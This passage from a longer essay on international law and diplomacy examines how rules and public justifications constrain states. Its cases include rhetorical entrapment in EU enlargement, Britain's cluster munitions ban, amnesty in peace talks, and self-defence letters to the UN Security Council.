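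In 1939 the rules at least gave governments wording to use. A government could ask its enemy to confirm that it would observe the Geneva Protocol, which was much easier than proposing a new limit in the first week of a war. Even here, it is uncertain how much more the rules did. Diplomats had written rules about gas, bombers and submarines because these weapons were fairly new and frightened people, and the same fear might have led governments to discuss them with no treaty at all.

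Putting one issue on the agenda can also push others off it. Howse and Teitel argue that this happened in the Balkans after the wars of the 1990s. Policymakers came to identify peace and reconstruction with prosecutions at the UN's tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, and paid relatively little attention to local truth commissions, grass-roots democratic institutions and the rebuilding of civil society. During the 2006 war in Lebanon, public debate about who had committed war crimes overshadowed Hezbollah's entrenchment in the country and Syria's role. In Serbia's talks on joining the European Union, cooperation with the tribunal became the central issue, at the expense of the broader political and economic case for membership.

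Howse and Teitel discuss these examples only briefly and do not compare them with similar conflicts where criminal law played a smaller part. The Serbian example also looks better now than it did when they wrote in 2010. Serbia arrested Ratko Mladić, the Bosnian Serb general whom the tribunal most wanted, in May 2011, and the EU made it a candidate for membership the following March. The narrow agenda may have crowded out other issues, but it did lead to Mladić's arrest.

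Norms can also remove an option that negotiators once took for granted. For centuries, a state that lost a war could sign away a province, and other governments would accept the new border. O'Mahoney (2024), in *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War*, describes how conquests, peace treaties and changes of state boundaries have declined or disappeared. Wars continue, but they increasingly end with one side holding what it has taken, and other states often refuse to recognise the result as legal. Non-recognition discourages conquest, but it also makes some wars harder to end formally, because the loser can refuse to cede the land and the winner cannot get clear title to it.

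### When each side has a rule of its own

A focal point needs a single rule, or at least one that both sides consider relevant. At sea, there have often been several. States traditionally claimed waters up to about three nautical miles from their coasts, but after 1945 they began to claim much larger areas, and conferences and courts produced new rules in response. No central authority could declare the old rules invalid. Yüksel (2024), in *The Law Behind Dispute Onset*, argues that each new rule therefore added to the rules a government could choose from.

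Suppose two neighbours have to divide the seabed between them. One's coast bulges outwards and the other's curves inwards. A line at equal distance from both coasts favours the first, so it cites the 1958 convention that recommends such lines. The second prefers a division on "equitable" principles and cites the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 1969 that West Germany did not have to accept equidistant lines with Denmark and the Netherlands. Each has a respectable rule to cite, and each can expect the other to insist on a different line.

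Huth and colleagues warned that contested principles were unlikely to help settle disputes. Yüksel argues that they also start new ones. Using data on every pair of coastal states with a maritime boundary to draw since the Second World War, he finds strong evidence that disputes were more likely to begin when authoritative sources disagreed about the law. Law still limited the claims, because a government that wanted other states to recognise its 200-mile zone had to accept that its neighbours could claim one too. In 1976 the United States and Mexico both extended their jurisdiction to 200 miles and then exchanged notes to divide the overlap.

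A related problem is that vague wording may not point to any particular outcome. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires states to divide their overlapping continental shelves by agreement so as to reach "an equitable solution", but it doesn't define the term, so any government can describe its preferred line as equitable. The evidence on the convention is mixed, however. Mitchell and Owsiak, cited by Yüksel, found fewer new maritime disputes after states signed it. They suggest that later court decisions let governments anticipate how a judge would rule. If so, those decisions provided the focal point that the convention's text lacks.

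### Amnesty and the duty to prosecute

A clear rule can also prevent a settlement by forbidding a concession needed to reach it. Governments have often ended civil wars by promising rebels that they would not face trial. International law now restricts that promise. Treaties on torture and on war crimes in conflicts between states oblige governments to prosecute suspects or hand them over, and since 2002 the International Criminal Court has been able to act when national courts do not. However, a 1977 protocol on civil wars urges governments to grant "the broadest possible amnesty" once the fighting ends. The UN and the Red Cross interpret this as excluding war crimes.

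The restriction became an obstacle to peace talks in Uganda. Under a law passed in 2000, the government had offered amnesty to the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group notorious for abducting children. It also referred the conflict to the ICC, which in 2005 issued warrants for the group's leader, Joseph Kony, and four of his commanders. When talks began in 2006, the rebels wanted the warrants withdrawn, but only the court could do that. The UN Security Council could at most suspend proceedings for renewable one-year periods. The negotiators proposed trials before a special division of Uganda's High Court, which might have persuaded the ICC to stand aside. Kony did not show up to sign the final agreement in 2008, and the war resumed.

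The warrants may not have caused the deal to fail. Kony may never have intended to sign, and some observers think the warrants helped bring the rebels to the talks by making it harder for Sudan to support them. But they did turn a question of degree into a yes-or-no question. The two sides could bargain over where the fighters would assemble or how much aid the north would receive, whereas a warrant is either in force or not, and neither side at the table controlled that.

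Colombian negotiators had more room to bargain under similar rules. Colombia belongs to the ICC, whose prosecutor was watching the country, so the government could not safely offer the FARC guerrillas a general amnesty for atrocities. The FARC's leaders would not sign a deal that sent them to prison. The 2016 agreement offered amnesty for rebellion and related political crimes, but those responsible for the gravest crimes would go before a special tribunal. If they admitted the full truth early, they would serve five to eight years of restricted liberty and reparative work outside prison. Both sides could keep their main demand because the duty to prosecute left the form of punishment open. Voters narrowly rejected the first version after opponents attacked it as too lenient, and Congress approved a revised one that retained the sentences served outside prison.

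## How the need to give reasons limits what states can demand

Colombia's government had to defend its peace deal with the FARC to voters at home and to the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, so it needed reasons that neither would dismiss. Most governments face a milder version of this problem when they negotiate. They want something because it suits them, but they need the approval of others who gain nothing by agreeing. So they appeal to a general principle, which those others may later apply to them.

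Suppose a state whose coast bulges outwards tells a regional conference that equidistance is the only fair way to divide a seabed. The conference agrees, and the state gets the line it wanted. Ten years later it has to divide a bay with a different neighbour, and an equidistant line there would put an oil field on the neighbour's side. The state can still ask for another line, but the neighbour will quote the old speech, and the state will have to explain why equidistance is unfair in this case. If it can't find an explanation that other governments will accept, it may have to ask for less. Political scientists call it rhetorical entrapment when a government's own earlier statements leave it with no acceptable argument against a position, so that it has to go along with it.

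This can happen without a court, and even if the state never believes in equidistance. But the state must want something from its audience, and the principle must be definite enough to count against the state.

### Why a selfish speaker asks for less

In *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation* (2005), the French version of a 1995 essay, the political theorist Jon Elster asks why anyone with a selfish aim would argue for it when they could bargain, by trading threats and promises, or call for a vote. His examples come mainly from two assemblies that wrote constitutions, the Federal Convention in Philadelphia in 1787 and the French Constituent Assembly of 1789–91. He assumes for the sake of argument that every speaker was rational and selfish, though he considers this unrealistic.

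He gives several reasons why self-interested parties might argue from principle. A speaker who seems to stand on principle looks unlikely to compromise, so others may give way. This is most useful to speakers who have little to threaten with. A coalition can use the language of the public interest to hide a private bargain from the people it will hurt. An impartial argument can persuade listeners who have no stake of their own, even if they know the speaker has one. A social norm may also penalize those who openly plead their own interest. Finally, when a strong party offers an impartial reason, a weaker one can give in without humiliation, which may stop it from doing something destructive instead.

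The need to give reasons limits what states can demand only if some listeners sincerely care about impartial reasons, since nobody would pretend to have principles if everyone knew that no one had any. Elster suspects that a few sincere people can lead many others to imitate them, but calls this speculation.

Presenting self-interest as principle limits what people can demand. Elster imagines rich people who want a tax cut for all the rich and only the rich. They could argue that it will eventually benefit everybody, but listeners will suspect an argument that fits their interest so neatly. A cut for some of the rich and some of the poor has a better chance. The rich therefore do best with an argument that departs from their interest enough to be believed but still wins them something worthwhile. They get less than they wanted, and some poorer people get something. Elster calls this "the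 civilizing force of hypocrisy" and expects it to produce fairer decisions, on average, than bargaining does.

Demands that come with reasons may still be quite unfair. In the 1920s Yale wanted to admit fewer Jewish students but, after a recent scandal at Harvard, did not want to announce quotas. It adopted a policy of geographical diversity, which reduced admissions from New York, where many Jewish applicants lived. The policy was still meant to exclude Jews, but disguising that purpose moderated its effect, because a geographical rule could also help a Jewish applicant from Milwaukee and hurt a Protestant from Hoboken.

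Sometimes a speaker can find an impartial principle that supports their full demand. At the Constitutional Convention in Philadelphia, delegates from large states wanted Senate seats in proportion to population, and argued that individuals deserved equal treatment. Delegates from small states wanted the same number of seats for every state, and argued that states deserved equal treatment. Both arguments were impartial, so neither side had to moderate its demand. Impartial argument had more effect on how the convention treated states that would join the Union later. Some delegates tried to make the constitution favor the original states, but the argument for giving future states equal influence won, even though those states had no delegates there.

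Speakers also disguise their threats. On 30 June 1787 Gunning Bedford of Delaware told the Convention that if the large states dissolved the confederation, the small ones would find a foreign ally. Gouverneur Morris replied on 5 July that if persuasion did not unite the country, the sword would. Hugh Williamson, another delegate, said Morris had only been describing the likely results of anarchy, and Bedford recast his remark as a prediction. Elster calls such statements warnings, because they concern events outside the speaker's control. Warnings are more respectable than threats, but a speaker can use them only if the danger is believable as a forecast.

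### Yielding without being persuaded

Elster focuses mainly on the speaker who makes a demand, while Ronald Krebs and Patrick Thaddeus Jackson (2007), in *Twisting Tongues and Twisting Arms*, focus more on how the other side comes to give in. Their model has a claimant, an opponent and a public that both want on their side. The claimant describes the issue and argues that a policy follows from that description. The opponent can accept the description but deny that the policy follows, or reject the description and offer another. Either reply works only if the public would regard it as legitimate. Krebs and Jackson call it rhetorical coercion when an opponent runs out of such replies and gives in, or at least stops objecting.

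Because the model doesn't require the opponent to change its mind, it is also easier to test than a theory of persuasion. Researchers can read what a minister said in public and note which replies nobody tried, but they cannot see whether the minister has come to believe something.

Krebs and Jackson illustrate the model with the Druze, an Arabic-speaking minority in Israel. Israel has conscripted Druze men since 1956, and Israeli leaders had long treated military service as a mark of full citizenship. When the Druze demanded equal treatment because they served, Jewish politicians could hardly refuse without contradicting what they had said about service. Most other Arab citizens are not conscripted, so they could not make the same argument.

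### How the EU came to promise membership

After 1989 the new democracies of Central and Eastern Europe asked to join the European Community, which soon became the European Union (EU). Of its twelve members, only Britain, Denmark and Germany wanted an early commitment to admit them. In *The Community Trap* (2001), the political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig attributes most of these positions to self-interest. Germany would gain from trade and stability across its eastern border. France feared that enlargement would shift power towards Germany. Britain's Conservative government apparently hoped that a larger Community would integrate less.

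Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland benefited most from the common budget and worried about losing money to the candidate countries. About 80% of the budget went on farm and regional policies that the candidates would also qualify for. Schimmelfennig cites an estimate that the candidates' economies were worth only 3% of the EU's, but they had farmland equal to 44% of its total.

The candidates had little bargaining power. Most of them did between 40% and 65% of their trade with the EU, while the region accounted for no more than about 5% of members' external trade on average. Their first terms reflected this weak position. The association agreements, which the Community began signing in December 1991, freed trade in industrial goods but made exceptions for farm products, textiles, coal, iron and steel, where the candidates could compete. Portugal blocked further concessions on textiles, and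 France blocked them on beef. The agreements recognised membership as the candidates' "final objective", but not as the Community's.

Eighteen months later, at a summit in Copenhagen, the same twelve governments agreed that the associated countries "shall become members". Their interests and the balance of power had not changed enough to explain the agreement, and Schimmelfennig finds no evidence that the supporters had bought off the opponents. He argues that the opponents were trapped by what they and their predecessors had said for decades.

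The European Community's founding treaty let "any European state" apply. During the Cold War, the Community's leaders regularly regretted the division of the continent, which risked little while the communist countries could not join. In December 1989 they were still promising to work towards "overcoming the divisions of Europe", and the new governments in the east treated this as an offer of membership. Hungary's representatives pointed out that the Community had admitted Spain and Portugal for political reasons despite the economic problems. Central European negotiators added that the Community's agreements with Greece and Turkey in the early 1960s had mentioned future membership.

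Supporters inside the Community made similar arguments. Margaret Thatcher said in 1990 that the Community could not call these countries part of Europe and then claim to be "so exclusive that we won't admit them". Jacques Delors, the president of the European Commission, mocked governments that made fine speeches "with a sob in your voice on Sunday" and opposed trade concessions on Monday.

Schimmelfennig considers three ways in which the opponents might have answered:

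| Possible reply | Why it did not work |
|---|---|
| Reject the idea of a Europe open to all its democracies | The members' own Community rested on this idea, and they had endorsed it in public for decades |
| Attack the motives of those who appealed to it | Britain was vulnerable to this, but Germany and the Commission were plainly committed to integration, and nobody could doubt Václav Havel's record |
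| Deny that the candidates qualified | They were not ready, but the supporters were asking for a commitment and did not propose to admit them at once |

France's better argument was that the Community should integrate more deeply before admitting new members. This appealed to a value the members shared, and it delayed enlargement for a while. But Germany and the Commission had wanted both deeper integration and enlargement from the start.

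The supporters also moved in small steps that were awkward to oppose. The Commission's draft association agreements went beyond its instructions by stating that they would help the candidates join, and no member formally objected. In 1991 France signed treaties with Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland that backed their hopes of membership, while still obstructing a commitment by the Community. Hungary's prime minister, József Antall, then announced that he trusted the French president's word. Accession talks opened with five countries in March 1998. Eight countries from the region joined in 2004 and two more in 2007.

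The dispute over which candidates should go first shows the moderating effect that Elster describes. In 1997 the Commission proposed to start with four Central European countries and Estonia. Denmark and Sweden mainly wanted the Baltic states included, while Italy favoured Bulgaria and Romania. Instead of pressing for these countries, all three argued that the EU should not draw a new line across Europe, which obliged them to support every candidate. The EU then formally opened the accession process to all ten, though it held detailed negotiations with only five at first.

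The opponents meanwhile fought over money. One observer quoted by Schimmelfennig noticed that at summit after summit, members hardly discussed the goal of accession but found minor trade concessions very difficult. The final terms were also hard on the newcomers. Their farmers started on 25% of the direct payments made to farmers in the older members, and most of the older members restricted the entry of eastern workers for several years. The principle made it hard to refuse membership, but bargaining power still affected the terms.

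Schimmelfennig admits that he has no direct evidence of leaders worrying about their credibility. His main evidence is that they did not object, which can have other causes. He also accepts that the 1993 promise was easier to give because it had no date and so required fairly little of the members. Andrew Moravcsik and Milada Anna Vachudova (2003), in *National Interests, State Power, and EU Enlargement*, argued that letting the candidates in served the members' long-term interests at a modest cost. This helps explain why the members went through with enlargement, but it is less helpful in explaining why, in the early 1990s, the nine of the twelve that wanted to put off any commitment found it so hard to say so.

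Ukraine has made similar appeals. It applied to join the EU five days after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, and Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Can rhetorical action open the door to the next EU enlargement* describes President Zelenskyy as using the Community's own rules and values to overcome successive obstacles. Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues (2024), in *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis*, debate whether the theory still applies. Hungary is a hard case for it because Prime Minister Viktor Orbán openly opposed accession talks with Ukraine, while the reluctant governments of the 1990s had avoided openly opposing talks with the countries to their east. In December 2023 Orbán left the room while the other leaders approved the talks. The Commission had unblocked about €10 billion for Hungary the day before, so this looks at least as much like a bargain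 as like entrapment.

### Britain's "smart" cluster munitions

A cluster munition scatters bomblets over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. In *Rhetorical Entrapment and Normative Enticement*, Margarita Petrova (2016) traces how Britain went from resisting a ban on these weapons to championing one.

By late 2006 governments had made little progress on cluster munitions under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus, so Norway started separate talks. In February 2007, 46 governments, including Britain's, agreed in Oslo to conclude a treaty against cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians". This wording allowed states to argue that some cluster munitions caused acceptable harm, and Britain tried to do so. The next month it withdrew its "dumb" cluster munitions from service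 but wanted to keep two other types, including an artillery shell whose M85 bomblets were supposed to destroy themselves if they failed to explode on impact.

Britain had thus made the danger to civilians the test of which weapons it could keep. Deminers could check this by counting unexploded bomblets, whereas a purely military justification would have been difficult for them to challenge. Israel had fired M85 bomblets into southern Lebanon in 2006. In December 2007 Norwegian People's Aid, a demining charity, published a study with Norwegian defence researchers and a British bomb disposal consultancy. They put the failure rate there at around 10%, whereas users of the weapon had spoken of about 1%. By the standard Britain had chosen, the M85 should now be banned.

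During the final negotiations in Dublin, Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced on 28 May 2008 that Britain would give up its two remaining types of cluster munition. Two days later, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions. The "enticement" in Petrova's title also helps explain the decision, because a government that had been losing the argument could now win praise for leading the way.

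Britain still secured a provision it cared about, which lets treaty members take part in military operations with states that have not joined. In practice, this meant the United States. Britain also probably lost little militarily by giving up the weapons, since several retired British commanders had publicly called for a ban. A government with the same record of public statements might have held out longer over a weapon its generals considered indispensable.

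The American record suggests that the negotiating setting mattered too. In July 2008 the Pentagon also adopted a reliability standard, promising that after 2018 it would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. The United States had stayed out of the Norwegian-led talks, so it never had to defend that standard to governments whose agreement it needed, and in November 2017 it dropped the deadline.

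### A text that dissidents could quote

People without a vote can also use a government's words against it. The Soviet leadership signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975 largely because the Act recognised Europe's postwar borders, and accepted its human rights clauses as part of the deal. The Soviet press printed the Act in full. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents set up a group in Moscow to report violations of it. The police arrested Orlov the following year, and a court later sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp.

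People who quoted the Helsinki Final Act could make demands that their government had already accepted in writing, though the Act clearly did not protect them. It also provided for follow-up meetings where Western diplomats could raise their cases. Soviet diplomats still wanted the borders that the Act recognised, so dismissing the rest of it was awkward for them.

### Who punishes a bad reason?

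According to Schimmelfennig, public support for EU enlargement was low and falling, and no government had to fear losing an election by resisting it. Opponents instead risked their standing with other governments and with the Commission, whose goodwill they needed on many other issues.

On some questions, a government may also lose support at home because people think it has broken a commitment or given a bad reason. Political scientists call this an audience cost. It is hard to measure in real disputes because governments usually avoid situations where they expect to lose support this way. Researchers therefore give randomly chosen groups different versions of a story and compare their reactions.

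In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Michael Tomz (2007) had 1,127 American adults read about a country that invaded its neighbour. In one version, the US president stayed out of the conflict, and 33% disapproved. In another, the president threatened to use force and then stayed out, and 49% disapproved. The United States stayed out in both versions, so the extra 16 percentage points reflect the president's inconsistency.

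Failing to carry out a threat differs from breaking international law, but survey respondents seem to care about the law too. In *International Law, Military Effectiveness, and Public Support for Drone Strikes*, Sarah Kreps and Geoffrey Wallace (2016) showed Americans criticisms of their country's drone strikes. Legal criticism reduced support, and it had more influence than doubts about whether the strikes worked. In *Rulers or Rules?*, Anton Strezhnev, Beth Simmons and Matthew Kim (2019) surveyed people in the United States, Australia and India about restrictions on refugees. Respondents who read that a restriction probably violated international law supported it less, by at most 10 percentage points. An effect of that size could matter in a closely divided country, but would hardly stop a popular policy.

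People with firm opinions are also harder to persuade. In *Promises or Policies?* (2014), Stephen Chaudoin told Americans about a trade policy that would break an international agreement. The news mainly affected those without strong views on trade. This fits Elster's suggestion that impartial arguments help win over people with no stake.

Legal arguments can even backfire. *A Nationalist Backlash to International Refugee Law*, by Kevin Cope and Charles Crabtree (2020), reports an experiment in Turkey, where millions of Syrians had taken refuge. Respondents who learned that international law obliged Turkey to accept refugees became less willing to accept them. Appeals to foreign rules may be a poor way to persuade people who already resent outside pressure.

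There is less evidence from autocracies. In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019), Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe surveyed Chinese citizens about their country's territorial disputes. Respondents disapproved more of inaction if the government had explicitly threatened force, much as Americans did. But they liked vague tough talk even when the government didn't act on it. They also viewed restraint more favorably when the government justified it by pointing to future success. So an autocracy may lose some public support by breaking a clear commitment, but it can limit that loss by keeping its statements vague or giving a reason its public likes. The experiment concerned threats and national pride, and does not show that Chinese citizens would punish a breach of international law.

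All these experiments probably make it too easy for people to notice a broken rule. The researcher tells respondents that a rule was broken, whereas a real government would dispute the charge and perhaps reinterpret the rule, as the Reagan administration did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard's *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) examined actual crises and found that leaders seldom make threats clear enough to commit them to act, and that the public cares more about the policy than about consistency. Governments can be just as careful to avoid committing themselves when they make statements of principle.

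States can also negotiate in private. The Philadelphia convention met in secret, and James Madison later said that delegates would have felt bound to stick to their positions if they had taken them in public. Secrecy let them change their minds, but it also let them bargain more bluntly. Delegates from the southern states made little attempt to defend slavery on moral grounds. They threatened to leave the Union and warned that their states would not ratify a constitution that harmed slaveholders. Elster thinks a public debate might have forced them to be less blunt.

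Publicity also has drawbacks. In Paris the deputies debated before noisy spectators and competed to sound the most radical. When both sides have publicly taken a stand on principle, neither can easily retreat, and they may fail to reach an agreement. Elster's ideal is reasoned argument in private, but he concedes that private talks tend to turn into bargaining.

### Is the talk too cheap to matter?

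Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, two American law professors, doubt that the need to give reasons limits states much. In *The Limits of International Law* (2005), they argue that governments justify themselves in moral and legal terms whatever they are doing. Legal language is convenient because it isn't tied to any one religion or civilisation, so a government can use it with many audiences at once. In their view, everyone expects such talk and it takes little effort, while self-interest decides what states do.

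Howse and Teitel argue that if every government knew the others acted only from self-interest, none would try to persuade the others by offering justifications. They conclude that the audience for such justifications must include citizens who care about justice. Goldsmith and Posner would have trouble ignoring those citizens, because their own theory bases a state's interests partly on what its people want.

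The reply is good, but it only shows that somebody is listening. Goldsmith and Posner can answer that a government which refused to talk about law and justice would stand out as dangerous, so all governments do it and nobody learns anything, much as job applicants all wear suits to interviews. To show that reasons limit demands, we need examples of governments that accepted worse terms because of what they had said. Britain's loss of the M85 is fairly good evidence, and the promise of EU membership is at least suggestive.

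The European case also suggests that promises that are easy to make can become hard to honor. For thirty years the Community's leaders could safely welcome all of Europe's democracies, since half the continent could not accept the invitation. That is probably why they worded it so generously. By the time of the Copenhagen summit they had reason to expect that honoring it would be a burden, and they were more careful. They promised membership to countries that achieved stable democracy, a working market economy and the ability to take on EU law, but added that the Union's own "capacity to absorb new members" would also be an important consideration.

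## How states bend a rule, and what the attempt costs them

The EU's leaders could attach conditions to their promise in Copenhagen because they were still writing it. A government that finds an old commitment inconvenient has to work with wording it has already accepted, though it can still argue about what the words mean, whether an exception applies or what happened.

### Five ways to bend

The simplest way to bend a rule is to read one of its terms broadly. The UN Charter lets states use force in self-defence but doesn't define the "self". In 1976 Israeli commandos flew to Entebbe airport in Uganda and freed about a hundred hostages from a hijacked plane. Israel called this self-defence, though nobody had attacked its territory. Ian Hurd's *The permissive power of the ban on war* (2016) treats the raid as the classic example of a now common reading of "self" that includes a state's citizens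 abroad.

Japan stretched an exception to the ban on commercial whaling. Members of the international whaling convention voted for the ban in 1982, but the convention still let each government issue permits to kill whales for research. Japan started a research programme in the Antarctic in 1987, soon after the ban took effect. *Evading international law* (Búzás 2017) reports that Japan killed more than 10,000 whales under this programme and its successor, and that the successor produced two peer-reviewed papers. This worked while Japan was the only judge of its own permits. But in 2007 it accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), and in 2014, after Australia sued, the court ruled against it. Japan left the convention in 2019 and openly resumed commercial whaling, but it gave up the Antarctic hunt and whaled only in its own waters.

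Búzás focuses mainly on complying with only the letter of a rule, which he calls evasion. In 2001 Britain stationed immigration officers at Prague airport to turn back likely asylum seekers, most of them Roma, before they could leave the Czech Republic. British courts agreed that this did not breach the 1951 Refugee Convention, which defines a refugee as someone outside their own country. But in 2004 the House of Lords held that the officers had discriminated against Roma on racial grounds, so following the Convention's wording did not protect Britain under other law.

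Compliance with only the letter of a rule can be hard to distinguish from ordinary compliance. To identify it, Búzás looks for behaviour that makes little sense except as a way round a rule. For example, international banking standards once made credit guarantees lasting more than a year expensive, so banks issued 364-day guarantees and kept renewing them.

Some governments accept the rule but deny the facts. After a chemical attack on a Syrian town in April 2017, the United States fired missiles at Syrian forces. Russia condemned the strikes but did not defend chemical weapons. President Putin blamed Syrian rebels for the attack, and a year later questioned whether the attack had happened. Anette Stimmer argues in *Alternate Endings of Norm Contestation* (2025) that such denials do relatively little harm to the norm, because the two sides might have agreed if they had accepted the same facts.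 But denying the facts puts a government in conflict with anyone who can check them. When international investigators blamed the Syrian government in autumn 2017, Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate.

A government can also accuse the other side first. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it claimed, among other things, to be preventing genocide. Few international lawyers found its arguments persuasive, according to the University of Essex (2026), but the accusation gave Ukraine a way to sue. Both countries belong to the Genocide Convention, which lets the ICJ hear disputes about it, and Ukraine filed its case within days. In March 2022 the court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations. Russia ignored the order, and in 2024 the court narrowed the case to whether Ukraine had committed genocide, leaving out the legality of the invasion. That limited Ukraine's gain, but without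 Russia's accusation, Ukraine would have struggled to get the invasion before the court at all.

### Four ways the argument can end

Whether a state succeeds in bending a rule depends largely on how other governments react, because usually no court has the power to decide. Jeremy Greenstock, Britain's UN ambassador when it joined the invasion of Iraq in 2003, later told an inquiry that lawyers still disagreed about whether the war was legal and that nobody could settle the matter conclusively. Stimmer's *The Politics of International Norms* opens with this testimony.

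Stimmer splits each argument about a norm into a justification and the action it is supposed to support. Other states can accept or reject either one, which gives four outcomes:

| Outcome | Justification | Action | Example | Effect on the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Agreed | Agreed | After the attacks of 11 September 2001, most states accepted that self-defence covered force against a state harbouring the terrorists, and accepted the war in Afghanistan | States know best what to expect next time |
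| Recognition | Agreed | Disputed | The UN Security Council and the EU's highest court agreed that people on a terrorism blacklist deserved due process, but not on who should review their cases | Clearer than if both were disputed |
| Neglect | Disputed | Agreed | In 2011 the Security Council approved a no-fly zone over Libya, though China and Russia did not accept a general responsibility to protect civilians as the reason | Uncertain, because the next case reopens the argument |
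| Impasse | Disputed | Disputed | Western governments and Russia still disagree about Kosovo's independence | Weaker, if the dispute lasts |

Stimmer expects agreement on a justification to last longer than agreement on an action. Libya fits this expectation, because Russia had never accepted the general reason for intervening and so had little to retract when it later resisted resolutions on Syria. It argued that the overthrow of Libya's government had gone beyond the no-fly zone. But a brief impasse may do no lasting damage. For example, the dispute over patented medicines ended in 2001, when the United States dropped a case against Brazil and agreed that HIV counted as a public health emergency.

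In Stimmer's scheme, a norm is stronger when states expect each other to apply it in a particular way, even if that way doesn't serve the norm's original purpose. After 2001 the right of self-defence became clearer through a wider reading that weakened the ban on force. Stimmer also treats silence as approval once one reading is likely to prevail. This matches how international law develops, but a small state may keep quiet only because annoying the United States is too risky.

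A dispute can pass through several of these outcomes. The International Criminal Court was due to open on 1 July 2002. The United States had not joined it and wanted to keep American peacekeepers out of its reach. It demanded a general exemption, citing Article 98 of the court's statute, which protects certain agreements with other states, and vetoed the renewal of the UN mission in Bosnia to press the demand. Other members of the Security Council replied that the relevant provision was Article 16, which later mattered in Uganda and allows the Council to suspend proceedings for a year at a time. At this stage the two sides disagreed about both the justification and the action, which is an impasse.

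The United States then accepted Article 16 but proposed that the exemption renew automatically every year unless the Council decided otherwise. Since the United States could veto any such decision, the exemption would in practice have been permanent. The two sides now agreed on the justification but disagreed about what it allowed, a situation Stimmer calls recognition. Other governments cited the statute's negotiating record to show that Article 16 did not permit automatic renewal. The United States had trouble rejecting that record after accepting the article, and on 12 July the Council granted an exemption for one year.

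That limit mattered because the exemption would have continued under the United States' own proposal. The Council renewed it in 2003, but in June 2004, weeks after photographs showed American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, the United States gave up seeking another renewal because it lacked the votes. By then the United States had other protection, since it had persuaded dozens of governments to promise separately not to hand Americans over to the court. How much the episode clarified is also debatable, because several states thought that even the one-year exemption bent Article 16, which they understood to be for particular cases.

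### What the bender concedes

If the United States had refused to discuss the court's statute, the other governments would have had no concession to build on. A state that bends a rule accepts that the rule applies. The ICJ reasoned similarly in its 1986 judgment in a case Nicaragua had brought against the United States, finding that a state that defends its conduct by citing an exception confirms the rule, whether or not the exception covers what it did.

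Other governments can later use a state's concession against it, which is one way rhetorical entrapment begins. In autumn 2002 the Bush administration argued that it could attack Iraq in preventive self-defence, before any threat had become imminent. France and others rejected this argument, and the administration switched to arguing that Iraq had violated Security Council resolutions. The war went ahead anyway, but the United States had not established a right of preventive self-defence, and critics could still cite that failure against it more than twenty years later.

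When a state makes an exception to a rule, other states may use it in ways the first state did not intend. When the United States recognised Kosovo in 2008, it called Kosovo a special case that set no precedent. Russia replied that there was "nothing so special about Kosovo". Later that year Russia recognised two breakaway regions of Georgia, and in 2014 it cited Kosovo to justify annexing Crimea.

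### Letters to the Security Council

The best record of such arguments is the letters states send to the UN Security Council when they claim to use force in self-defence. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the threat or use of force against other states. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" and requires states that use it to report to the Council immediately. They normally do so by letter, which the UN publishes. According to Just Security's *The United Nations in Hindsight* (2025), Mexico counted at least 78 invocations of Article 51 between 2021 and February 2025, a marked increase on earlier years.

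Governments disagree about whether a state has to wait for an attack before defending itself. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, insists that it does. The United States and some of its allies think a state may also act against an imminent attack.

States are inconsistent about sending the letters. When Thailand and Cambodia fought along their border in July 2025, both wrote to claim self-defence, but only Thailand cited Article 51. India sent no letter about its strikes on Pakistan that May, though its officials had publicly used the language of self-defence. Other states sometimes reply. In June 2025 Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid, an air base in Qatar that American forces use, and wrote to the Council about its right of self-defence. Qatar (2025) rejected the argument in a letter dated the same day.

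The United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Its acting ambassador, Shea (2025), wrote to the UN Security Council that the United States might act again in response to attacks or "threats of attacks". On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger war against Iran, and ten days later the United States sent the Council another letter.

In the United States' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), Ambassador Michael Waltz wrote that any analysis of the threat's imminence had to account for decades of Iranian conduct, beginning with the seizure of the American embassy in 1979. This is a broad reading of "imminent", which people normally use for something about to happen. Waltz also described the war as the latest stage of a conflict that the June 2025 letter had already covered, and accused Iran of "gaming the international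 legal system" by acting through armed groups such as Hezbollah.

In *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026), Brian Finucane, who used to help draft such letters for the US government, answered by citing earlier American statements. In 1981 the United States joined a unanimous Security Council vote condemning Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, and said that a state's capacity to injure another did not justify attacking it. In June 2025 the US defense secretary announced a ceasefire and the end of the "12-day war", and if that war had ended, the new one needed its own justification.

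Finucane writes that Spain and, at least initially, Britain restricted military cooperation with the United States to avoid complicity in a war they considered illegal. These allies may have had other reasons to stay out, and the war continued without their help, but the restrictions were a more tangible setback for the United States than criticism.

In April the State Department said in a longer defence, *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), that the United States was fighting "at the request of" Israel. The March letter had mentioned close cooperation with Israel but no request. The ICJ has held since 1986 that a state can fight in another's defence only if the victim requests it, so the addition filled a gap in the argument. It did not answer Finucane's main objection, that Iran had not carried out an armed attack first.

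The American government also gave different audiences slightly different reasons. In its report to Congress, the White House (2026) said the strikes would "advance vital United States national interests". That phrase is missing from the letter to the UN, whose Charter has no exception for national interests.

### Does a flexible rule license force?

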